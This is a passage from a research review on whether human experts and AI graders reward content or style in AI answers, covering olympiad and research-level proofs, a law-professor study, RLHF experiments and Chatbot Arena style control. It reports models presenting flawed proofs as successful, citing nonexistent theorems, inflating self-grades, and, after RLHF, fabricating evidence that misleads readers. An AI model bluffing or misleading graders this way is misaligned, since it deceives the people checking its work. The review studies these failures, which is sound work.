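| Choose a method in advance | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

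Accuracy fell in every case, while adjusted accuracy barely changed under the first three sets of restrictions. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models mostly could not derive the answers they had reached by shortcuts. The models sometimes could on the easier mathematics contest problems, since adjusted accuracy rose from 51.9% to 56.2% when they had to prove that their answer was the only one possible.

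Even under the strictest instructions, the models gave 80% as many correct answers as before. Adjusted accuracy fell by 3.4 points, so some of the lost answers had also rested on sound reasoning. It fell much more for Claude Opus 4.7, from 41.2% to 33.0%, and by less than one point for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The models were also poor at choosing which questions to decline. Under the strictest instructions, they were right on 43.0% of the questions they answered, only slightly more than the 41.5% they got right when they answered every question.

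Newer models often take fewer shortcuts. The share of flagged solutions fell from about 50% to 37% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 21% to 13% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50% in version 4.5 to 20% in 4.7, then rose to 35% in 4.8. A different AI judged each family, so the rates can't be compared between families. Ren and colleagues suspect that training encourages guessing when it rewards only the final answer, but they did not test this. Their study predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

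### The 2025 US olympiad

Marking whole proofs avoids disputes over which method an author intended, because any valid proof earns full marks. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Models had already matched top human contestants on AIME, a contest leading up to the olympiad where only the numerical answer is marked. Each model attempted every olympiad problem four times, and two experienced judges marked each attempt out of seven using a detailed marking scheme.

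The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.3, o3 got 9.1 and o4-mini got 8.0. The other seven got 2.0 or less. Three of the top four came out after the problems were public, so contamination may have helped them.

The olympiad is harder than AIME, which explains part of the difference in scores. Problem 5 shows how much the marking can matter too. It asks for all positive whole numbers *k* that make the following expression a whole number for every positive whole number *n*:

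(1/(*n* + 1)) × [C(*n*, 0)*ᵏ* + C(*n*, 1)*ᵏ* + … + C(*n*, *n*)*ᵏ*]

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. When *n* = 2, the expression is (2 + 2*ᵏ*)/3, which is a whole number only if *k* is even. This rules out every odd *k* in one line and suggests the correct answer, all even numbers. The hard part is proving that every even *k* works for every *n*. An exam marked only against an answer key would give full credit for "all even numbers", but no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven for its proof.

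Petrov and colleagues describe the solutions by o3-mini and o1-pro as clear and logically presented, but these models got only 0.9 and 1.2 points out of 42. QwQ and Gemini's Flash-Thinking, whose solutions were chaotic and barely readable, got 1.2 and 1.8. The models presented nearly every attempt as a successful solution. Only two attempts, both by o3 on Problem 2, included an admission that the model could not give a rigorous proof.

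The most common errors were leaps of logic. Models labeled crucial steps trivial, or generalized a pattern from small cases without proving it. Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited theorems that the judges could not find. On the geometry problem, 9 of the 44 attempts were correct, and all 9 used long algebraic calculations without any geometric insight. The judges accepted them because the proofs were valid, though someone looking for the intended method might have called them shortcuts.

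These results depended on human marking. When Petrov and colleagues gave o3-mini the marking scheme and a correct solution, it scored its own attempts at 19.5 points on average, while the human judges gave them 0.9.

### From 35 points to 42

Results improved quickly. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini scored 35 out of 42 points. The coordinators who mark the students' papers officially graded its solutions by the same criteria, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The IMO's president said that the graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow" (Dawn, 2025). OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model, which it says worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, like the contestants, without tools or internet access (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*).

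Some of the marking that summer may have been less formal. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a coordinator complains that representatives of AI companies carried laptops around the closing party and asked coordinators to evaluate solutions on the spot. Normally, coordinators use confidential marking schemes and discuss the marks with each other and with team leaders. The coordinator does not name a company, and Epoch AI considers the official grading a success. Google and OpenAI also published their proofs. A reader in the same online discussion checked the answers to three of the problems and thought all three would probably get full marks.

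Publicly available models were well behind. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly released contests, reports that the best of them outperformed the top 1% of human participants across its contests but scored below 40% on the IMO's proofs. Still, the jump since the spring was not a complete surprise, because o3-mini had already seemed close to solving many of the US olympiad problems in March, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*.

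A year later, two Chinese companies reported perfect scores. Chen (2026) covers the model from RedNote (Xiaohongshu) in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. GMA's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* adds that Huawei's system also scored the full 42 points, as did only seven of the 666 human contestants. RedNote says the organisers graded the AI solutions, and that the companies received the problems only after the students had finished.

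GMA also reports that an investor gave the problems to four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all four scored 42. The report does not identify who marked them, and AI markers still make many mistakes with olympiad proofs. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as markers on solutions with deliberate errors, and none agreed with the experts as closely as two experts agreed with each other.

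### Proofs of unpublished results

Olympiad problems have short solutions and follow familiar styles. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems from current research that the contributors have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how four AI systems attempted ten of these problems in late May and early June 2026. At least two expert referees reviewed each solution without knowing which system had produced it. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced a correct solution that needed minor revisions at most. The contributors had first tried the problems on several strong models, which solved none of them, so the set was hard by design.

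The referees repeatedly found solutions that treated the routine parts in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest step. Some solutions attributed a key claim to "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain the result. Checking against an answer key would not reveal these gaps, and a reader could easily mistake the detail for rigour. But the referees also found original work. One system impressed the contributors of a problem about random processes by solving it with a new approach that differed from their own proof.

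Finding the errors takes experts a long time. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, a mathematician says of the project's informal first round that the models solved perhaps eight problems between them and also produced thousands of pages of "garbage". A crucial mistake may sit deep inside a tedious calculation. (A proof in a language that a computer can check does not depend on a patient reader.)

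For the third batch, in October 2026, First Proof changed the marking to discourage bluffing. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a wrong proof could lose marks, while a blank response or a result openly presented as partial scored zero. Thirty experts gave separate marks for correctness, exposition and the attribution of earlier work. Correctness marks ran from −1 to 1, and a solution needed at least 0.5 to count as correct. The table gives the results from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

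| System | Main model | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege declined five problems and was right on three of the five it attempted. GPT-6 Astra worked alone, while ProofCouncil is a program that calls several models. According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run and GPT-6 Astra cost $36. Both solved two more problems than in the second batch, but *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two batches because the problems and the marking changed.

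The separate marks for correctness and exposition are strong evidence against the idea that these systems merely write well. First Proof reports that nine of ProofCouncil's ten proofs were correct, but a third of its responses got negative average marks for exposition. Reviewers considered the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. The mathematics was better than the writing on these problems, though the exact scores are uncertain because there were only ten.

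Kimi K3's results show that a model can do relatively well at avoiding shortcuts on exam questions and still write flawed proofs. It had the highest derivation-adjusted accuracy of the eleven models that Ren and colleagues tested, 41.7%, against 15.8% for GPT-5.2. Yet all of Humanize's proofs contained major errors, and First Proof's reviewers found the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, a stronger version of GPT-5.2. Exam questions usually need much shorter arguments than research problems, whose proofs in this batch could run to twelve pages, so a model may reason soundly on an exam question but be unable to do so throughout a research proof.

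The proof tests cover only mathematics. For physics and chemistry, the best evidence here comes from the AI judge, which missed 42% of the shortcuts that experts found in physics and 56% in chemistry. Ren and colleagues did not examine GPQA Diamond, so we can't use their rates to estimate how many of a model's correct answers on it rest on sound reasoning.

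## Do human experts who mark written answers reward content or style?

Experts probably reward content more than style when they know the subject well. Readers who can't check an answer themselves are much easier to mislead, and a longer explanation makes them more confident whether or not the answer is right.

Fluency is most likely to raise a score when a person reads the whole response. A marker notices the prose immediately, but checking the content takes extra work, such as looking up a case or redoing a calculation. A marker who is short of time may rely on features that often accompany good work, such as length and a confident tone. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed responses that were assertive, flattering or long.

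### Sixteen law professors compare answers

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) tested how experts judge short answers about contract law. Researchers at Stanford University invited all sixty professors who had recently taught the subject from a particular casebook. Sixteen professors from fourteen US law schools took part.

The professors wrote the kind of questions first-year students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. Half are about what a case, statute or doctrine says, and the rest are about how the law applies to new facts or the policy behind a rule. In one question, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz Island, then shouts "I REVOKE!" through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway. The student asks whether the winner can insist on the prize.

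Each professor answered ten questions written by colleagues. The researchers asked them to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and to avoid research. Two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, also answered the questions. NotebookLM, a Google tool, could consult the casebook. The researchers told both systems to aim for about 90 words, the average length of the sample answers that professors had submitted with their questions, and removed obvious differences in formatting.

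The professors then acted as judges. In each comparison, they saw a question with two unlabelled answers and chose the one they would rather give to a student. They could not declare a tie, but they could flag either answer as poor enough to harm the student's learning. They made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between the two AI systems. A comparison took about 45 seconds in trials.

AI answers won 75.33% of their comparisons with professors' answers. All sixteen judges preferred the AI answers overall, though one did so in only 56% of cases. The least successful professor won 3% of comparisons with AI, and the most successful won 51%. On average, judges flagged 3.53% of AI answers and 12.06% of professors' answers as harmful. The rates for individual professors ran from 1% to almost 40%, so the best professors' answers were flagged less often than the AI systems' answers.

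The professors judged the answers in August 2025, so the result concerns models that are now more than a year old. (The researchers later used an AI judge to rank newer ones.)

### Predicting the winner from style

Salinas and colleagues tested whether the professors' choices could be predicted without considering what the answers meant. They first scored every answer on seven features, using only its words and sentence structure. "Clarity" was the Flesch reading-ease score, which is higher for shorter words and sentences. "Pedagogical support" was based on question marks and phrases that guide a student through the material.

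For each comparison, they subtracted one answer's scores from the other's. They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives the chance that answer A beats answer B as

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*b*₁*d*₁ + *b*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*₇*d*₇))

Each *d* is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each *b* is a coefficient that measures how strongly that feature is linked to winning. The last column of the table converts each coefficient into the chance that an answer would win if it scored one standard deviation higher on that feature and the two answers were otherwise equal.

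| Feature | Coefficient | 95% interval | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.634 | 0.474 to 0.795 | 65% |
| Confident tone | 0.060 | −0.029 to 0.148 | 51% |
| Nuance of reasoning | 0.018 | −0.061 to 0.097 | 50% |
| Organisation | −0.006 | −0.115 to 0.102 | 50% |
| Legal anchors (wording that ties the answer to the law) | −0.058 | −0.145 to 0.029 | 49% |
| Clarity | −0.262 | −0.391 to −0.133 | 43% |
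| Pedagogical support | −0.371 | −0.506 to −0.236 | 41% |

Only length had a significant positive link with winning. Confidence and good organisation, two of the main parts of fluency, had no detectable effect. Answers with longer words and sentences won more often, which could mean that the professors liked legal-sounding prose or that an accurate legal answer needs technical terms and qualifications.

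Length alone could raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 75% if the answer were about 1.7 standard deviations longer than its rival. The researchers therefore checked whether the differences in style were large enough to explain the AI systems' success. They used the regression to predict the AI answer's chance of winning each comparison, sorted the comparisons into ten groups by predicted chance, and compared the predictions with the results. The AI systems consistently won more often than predicted, and the gap was largest in the group where their chance based on style was lowest.

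This test could overstate the effect of style, because the regression did not include a variable for whether an AI wrote the answer. If AI answers tended to be both longer and more accurate, the coefficient for length would include some of the effect of accuracy. The predicted win rates would then be too high, but the AI systems' actual win rates still exceeded them.

But the seven features are a crude description of style. A professor might prefer an answer that reads smoothly to an awkward one with the same length, similar words and equally long sentences, but the regression would treat the two as equal. So the part of the AI advantage that the features don't explain includes unmeasured style as well as content. Salinas and colleagues conclude only that content explains at least part of the preference, and they warn that the coefficients do not establish cause and effect.

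### What the professors' choices can show

The professors' instructions were to consider clarity, doctrinal accuracy and usefulness for teaching, then to "go with your holistic judgment". If two answers were both correct, a professor could reasonably reward style by choosing the clearer one. A win rate of 75% therefore does not mean that the AI answers were more accurate in 75% of comparisons.

Some of the questions also had no single correct answer. Sarath Sanga, a Yale law professor and co-author of the study, says in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that in law "two opposing arguments can both be good". However, the professors who wrote the questions labelled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer, and the AI systems did about as well on these as on the others.

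The results by question type are some evidence that the professors looked at content. If they had been rewarding persuasive writing, the AI advantage should have been largest on questions that call for an argument. Gemini won 77% of comparisons on questions about what a case or statute says, where persuasion helps little, and 74% on questions that apply the law to new facts. The difference is too small to mean much, but it is in the opposite direction from what a preference for persuasive writing would produce.

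The professors' answers were probably not their best work. Writing 90 words in three minutes takes a steady 30 words a minute, which leaves no time to think. Hurried answers are likely to have more mistakes, less detail and worse prose, and we can't tell from the win rate which of these lost the professors the most comparisons. The study compares AI with the quick answer a professor would give a student after class, and a carefully prepared answer might do much better.

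Salinas and colleagues also argue that the professors applied a shared professional standard, because they agreed with each other more often than their common preference for AI required. But this test is too easy to pass. The researchers calculated the minimum agreement for each pair of answers from the same votes as the actual agreement, so the actual figure can never be lower. If four judges split two against two, for example, the formula gives a minimum of zero, but two of the six pairs of judges still agree, so the actual agreement is 33%.

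The agreement expected by chance is a better benchmark. If each professor picked Gemini at random 76% of the time, two professors would agree in about 64% of cases (0.76² + 0.24²). They actually agreed in about 77% of cases on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on the other two types. So except on policy questions, they agreed little more than their general preference for Gemini would produce. Even strong agreement would not show that they were rewarding content, because they could also prefer the same writing style.

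The harm flags are the closest the study comes to a check on content, but they are imperfect. A professor could flag an answer for being confusing as well as for being wrong, and could miss a mistake in 45 seconds. If the AI systems and the professors had given harmful answers equally often, the judges must have been 3.4 times as likely to notice the harm in a professor's answer (12.06 divided by 3.53), and good writing would have had to hide most of the AI systems' faults.

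### How well persuasive writing hides mistakes

Wen and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, and measured how often people approved its wrong answers. In RLHF, people rate a model's responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to write responses that the reward model rates highly. If people give good ratings to wrong answers that sound right, the model can learn to produce more of them.

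In one task, the model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The passages had about 5,000 tokens and would take roughly 15 minutes to read in full, but the 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

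The researchers trained the question-answering model once with ratings of arguments about these passages and once with general ratings from a public chatbot site. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed two simple tests, which imitated how the students checked programs. The table shows how much more often people approved the model's responses after training, and how often they approved wrong responses.

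| Task | Rise in approval, all responses | Wrong responses approved, before | Wrong responses approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, so most of the extra approval went to wrong responses. Before the training, the models often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence when they argued for wrong answers. Afterwards, their arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model made up quotations with economic statistics, and a reader wrote that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

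A response can mislead without being clear, as the programming results show. The wrong programs written after training were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated structure. The students could not follow the logic, so they relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed.

These results suggest a rough limit on how much good writing could have distorted the harm flags in the contracts study. In the worst case, readers rejected 53.3% of wrong answers before the model's training and 29.8% after it, so they were 1.8 times as likely to catch a mistake before the training. That is well below the contracts study's ratio of 3.4, and the law professors were judging material they teach every year. But the comparison is loose, because Wen and colleagues compared two versions of one small model, while the professors compared AI answers with human ones.

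### Faults in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the experiment's code, which they describe in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the passages so short during training that, in 86% to 88% of cases, the model did not have enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and the model could earn higher rewards only by sounding right.

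The three researchers repeated the training with the full passages and general ratings, using a newer model that they let reason step by step. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They did not repeat the training with ratings of arguments or run a new test with human readers. They also found shortened prompts in the programming task, but doubt that these explain most of the effect there.

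Wen and colleagues reply in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say that many companies with less computing power than the largest AI developers also shorten texts in training. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate human raters who have no time to check a long document.

The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it weakens the evidence about readers less. People with three minutes and a long passage to read approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers, whatever caused the model to argue for them persuasively. Many real markers have more time and know the subject, so they should do better.

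*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating for satisfaction, but the model also made more unverified claims and more often used true statements to mislead. This is evidence that a model can get high satisfaction ratings while becoming less honest, though a satisfaction rating is different from an exam mark.

### Longer explanations and trust

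In the contracts study, longer answers may have won because they contained more correct law. To measure the effect of length itself, researchers need to vary the length of the explanation while keeping the answer the same. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this with members of the public in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

In the study, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The models explained each answer in nine ways, combining three levels of stated confidence with three lengths. The shortest explanations gave only the answer and a stated confidence level, in about nine words. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Each of 179 participants saw 40 questions, each with one version of the explanation, and estimated the chance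 that each answer was correct.

Participants were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer or when the model wrote that it was sure. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A participant who was guessing would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 50% of the time. Participants did so 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the shortest ones, which is no real difference.

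Most of the participants did not know the subjects, so they could judge little besides the writing. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also gave their own answers after seeing the AI's, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the AI was right in 39%.

Stated confidence strongly affected the public's judgments, but a confident tone had no detectable effect on law professors' choices when they read about contracts. The two studies measured confidence differently, so the comparison is only suggestive, but we would expect this difference if experts relied more on their own knowledge.

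### Removing style from public rankings

Public rankings show how much style matters when anyone can vote. On the website Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, sees responses from two models and votes for the better one. The user has no answer key and may not know whether either response is correct.

The site turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength *β*. The chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their strengths. In August 2024, the site's organisers introduced "style control", which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. It adds differences in style to the same formula:

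P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*β*_A − *β*_B + *γ*₁*z*₁ + … + *γ*₄*z*₄))

Each *z* is the difference between the two responses in length or in the number of headings, lists or pieces of bold text. Each *γ* measures how much the difference in its *z* affects votes. The organisers divide each difference by the two responses' total, so that 20 extra tokens count for much more when the responses have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. They then put all the differences on a common scale.

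The contracts regression predicted the winner from style alone. Style control estimates the effects of style and model strength together, so a model's estimated strength reflects how often it would win if both responses had the same length and formatting.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and even less for headings and bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer responses tend to contain more lists. The table shows how the ranks of six models changed.

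| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

When the ranking was adjusted for length and formatting, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell well behind much larger models they had been level with. The top of the ranking stayed the same, so ChatGPT-4o's lead did not come from length or formatting. On a harder set of prompts, the adjustment moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second place to a tie for first.

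Style control can correct too much or too little. A response that works through a problem step by step is longer and also more likely to be right, so controlling for length can take away credit for good content. LMSYS acknowledges this and says that randomised trials would be needed to measure the effect of style properly. The original version could also correct too little, because it did not measure tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from the same project under its later name, adds controls for the number of emojis and for how positive or negative a response sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also controls for how long responses take to load.

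Developers can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the Arena. The organisers said this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made that clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025, a software developer's blog). They added the publicly released version to the ranking and changed their rules. A model tuned this way might gain votes without becoming more accurate, so a high rank shows only that voters like its responses.

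### Marking correctness and presentation separately

Experts can ignore good presentation when the marking requires them to check each step. For example, judges marking answers to the 2025 US olympiad problems gave o3-mini's clearly written proofs almost no marks. First Proof's experts marked correctness and exposition separately, and judged some correct proofs to be badly written. But even with separate marks, a clear explanation may make a marker more willing to believe a doubtful step.

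Researchers could measure that effect directly by writing each answer in two versions, one polished and one plain, with the same claims and mistakes. Each expert would mark one version, chosen at random, and any difference in the marks for correctness would come from style. Salinas and colleagues suggest randomising the style of answers in future work, though mainly to learn which features help in teaching. The experiment should also vary how much time experts have, since they can notice good prose in 45 seconds but often need longer to check a legal claim.

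## Do AI graders reward content or style?

AI graders mostly reward content when they have something specific to check it against, such as a worked solution or a criterion that names a fact. When they judge a response as a whole, style also affects the mark. A serious error in a well-written answer may not lower the mark if no marking criterion covers it.

### Three ways to mark with AI

Marking an open-ended exam means reading every response in full, which is slow and expensive when people do it. To mark one model by hand on HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, a person would have to make 48,562 yes-or-no decisions across 5,000 conversations, according to figures in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, estimates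 that people without specialist training take more than a thousand times as long as an AI grader and cost more than a thousand times as much.

Pombal and colleagues distinguish three common set-ups, and style can enter each of them differently:

- The grader gives the response an overall mark, for example out of 100. Anything about the response can influence the mark, including its length and tone.
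- The grader goes through a list of criteria (a rubric) and decides whether the response meets each one. Style can affect the verdict if a criterion is vague or is itself about clarity. Errors that no criterion covers cost nothing.
- The grader chooses the better of two responses. If they are about equally good, a small difference in layout or length can decide the result.

### Psychology essays from three universities

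OpRaise, a project led from the University of Cambridge, compared AI marks with official marks on 761 undergraduate psychology essays from 125 volunteers at three UK universities. Its *AI in University Assessment* gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers tried 27 prompts, from a one-line instruction to the full marking criteria with information about the expected spread of marks. They used a fifth of the essays to choose the best prompt for each model, then combined the three models' marks into a weighted average. The table compares that average with the human marks. The degree bands are the five UK classes, from first to fail. The rank correlation is 1 if the AI and the humans put the essays in the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

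| University | Essays | Same degree band | Average difference, out of 100 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.36 |

Across all the essays, the AI gave the right band about 44% of the time. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* says the researchers suspect that the range of grades explains the differences between universities. Cambridge had the narrowest range, so middling marks would often fall in the right band there. But a narrow range normally lowers a rank correlation, and Cambridge had the highest correlation, so the range can't be the whole explanation. The Cambridge essays were also all written in exam halls, while the Manchester Metropolitan essays were coursework.

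The AI marks rose with an essay's length, its range of vocabulary, the complexity of its sentences and the links between its ideas. The human marks were almost unrelated to any of these. Vocabulary was the strongest predictor of the AI marks, mainly because of the marks from Gemini and Claude.

OpRaise describes the effects of style on AI marks as small, or small to medium for vocabulary, so most of the variation in those marks must have come from something else. The project leader's statement in the university's announcement that AI marking "favours linguistic style over the substance of sound academic judgement" is therefore stronger than the results support. Human marks also vary from marker to marker, which could hide a weak link between those marks and length or vocabulary.

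The models also gave middling marks too often. Every model gave several points less to an essay that a human marked at 75, and several points more to one marked at 50. A second human marker would probably show some of the same pattern, because a very high or very low mark is partly due to chance.

Students wrote these essays, so we can only infer how the graders would treat answers written by AI. Nearly all models write grammatically and with a wide vocabulary, so style may explain less of the difference in marks between models than between students. Style could still raise every model's marks.

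### Physics questions, essays and plots

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), a Durham University study, compares several kinds of physics work. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 marked work that people had already marked. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the answers to the structured questions, so this part directly concerns AI-written answers, although from old and weak models.

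The graders marked answers to school and textbook questions first without a solution, then with the correct one, and then with a deliberately false one. The researchers made the false solutions by having DeepSeek alter the correct answers, for example by changing a sign or multiplying by ten.

The table shows results from the September 2026 version of the study. Each error is a share of the available marks. Every row uses the average of the five models' marks, except the last, which gives the range for the three models that could read images.

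| Work | What the graders received | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 771 university exam questions | No solution | 21.6% | 0.70 |
| 1,151 school and textbook questions | No solution | 12.7% | 0.85 |
| The same questions | Correct solution | 8.3% | 0.89 |
| The same questions | False solution | 31.6% | 0.77 |
| 55 scripts of five short essays | No guidance | 13.4% | 0.09 |
| The same scripts | Guidance on content | 12.9% | −0.04 |
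| The same scripts | Guidance and five marked scripts | 3.2% | 0.03 |
| 100 sets of 14 plots | A scoring scale and the student's notebook | 6% to 10% | 0.84 to 0.91 |

Giving the graders false solutions more than doubled their error. In five cases, all five graders gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks. This was partly because the instructions told them to compare each answer with the solution and be strict. But a wrong solution can still lower a model's score on an open-ended exam, just as a wrong answer key can on an exam marked against a key.

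The essay results are weak evidence of whether the AI graders rewarded content, because five experienced human markers hardly agreed on how to rank the scripts (an average correlation of 0.05). That left no reliable ranking for the AI graders to match. Showing them five marked scripts cut their error from 13 marks to 3 but did not improve their ranking. The spread of the human marks implies that a grader that gave every script 66 without reading it would be off by only about two and a half marks.

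Yeadon and colleagues conclude that AI marking is valid to the extent that the criteria refer to things a marker can check. A marker can check the answer to a structured question or the axes, units and labels on a plot, but a short essay on the philosophy of physics calls for an overall judgment.

This is a reasonable explanation, but the plots were also easier to rank because they ranged from very poor to excellent, while the essay marks clustered around 66. In the psychology study, AI graders ranked essays clearly better than chance, so the Durham result does not apply to all essays. The Durham researchers also did not test whether longer answers got higher marks.

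### The same content in a different style

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026) changed the style of answers while keeping their content the same, which neither university study did. It took 60 good answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing and reworded each in three versions, one with grammar mistakes, one in slang, and one in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, marked every version out of ten, with instructions to ignore writing style.

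Llama took 1.9 points off essays written in slang, and Qwen took off 1.2. Non-native phrasing lowered their scores by 1.35 and 0.9 points, and grammar mistakes by 0.6 and 0.3. In mathematics and programming, no rewording lowered scores by more than 0.4 points on average, even when a solution ended with "boom x = 4". Slang may make a persuasive essay less persuasive, so some of the essay penalty could be fair. The experiment also shows only that poor prose can lower the mark of a good answer, so it isn't evidence that wrong answers gain marks when they are well written.

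Formatting and length affect which of two answers a grader chooses. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five models compare pairs of answers to general questions, with ties allowed. In some pairs, one answer was plain prose and the other had the same content with formatting such as headings and lists. In others, one answer was a padded version of the other. The table gives the share of pairs in which the grader chose the formatted or padded answer, minus the share in which it chose the other one, so an unbiased grader would score zero.

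| Grader | Formatted over plain | Padded over short |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every model except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. Both answers in each pair had the same content, so graders who chose the formatted one were not rejecting a better answer. A harder test used 200 pairs in which one answer was clearly better and the other had superficial appeal. The five models chose the better answer 67% to 84% of the time.

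Writing style can also change the scores AI graders give to scientific ideas. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 research ideas from machine-learning conference papers and had a model rewrite each one in several styles, such as overconfident or visionary. Human reviewers checked a sample of the rewrites and found that 93% had kept their scientific content. Compared with a simple paraphrase, a change of style moved an AI grader's scores by 0.57 points on average. Clarity scores moved most, by about 1.2 points, which may be fair. Feasibility scores moved by 0.7 points, although wording has no bearing on whether an idea would work. These averages ignore direction, so they don't show how often the hyped wording raised a score.

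Ji and colleagues also paired good ideas in plain prose with empty or flawed ideas in persuasive prose. On average, four general-purpose models scored the good idea higher in only 55% of pairs. The other 45% includes ties, so the graders did not necessarily prefer the bad idea. Results varied widely between models. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored the good idea higher in 90% of pairs, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 12%.

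### Errors planted in good answers

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single error lowers the mark of an otherwise good medical answer. OpenAI's o3 wrote answers to questions from HealthBench and two similar exams. A second model added one error to each answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed warning, and left the rest unchanged. Automatic checks confirmed that the error was present and that the answer still read well. An AI grader then scored both versions with the exam's rubric.

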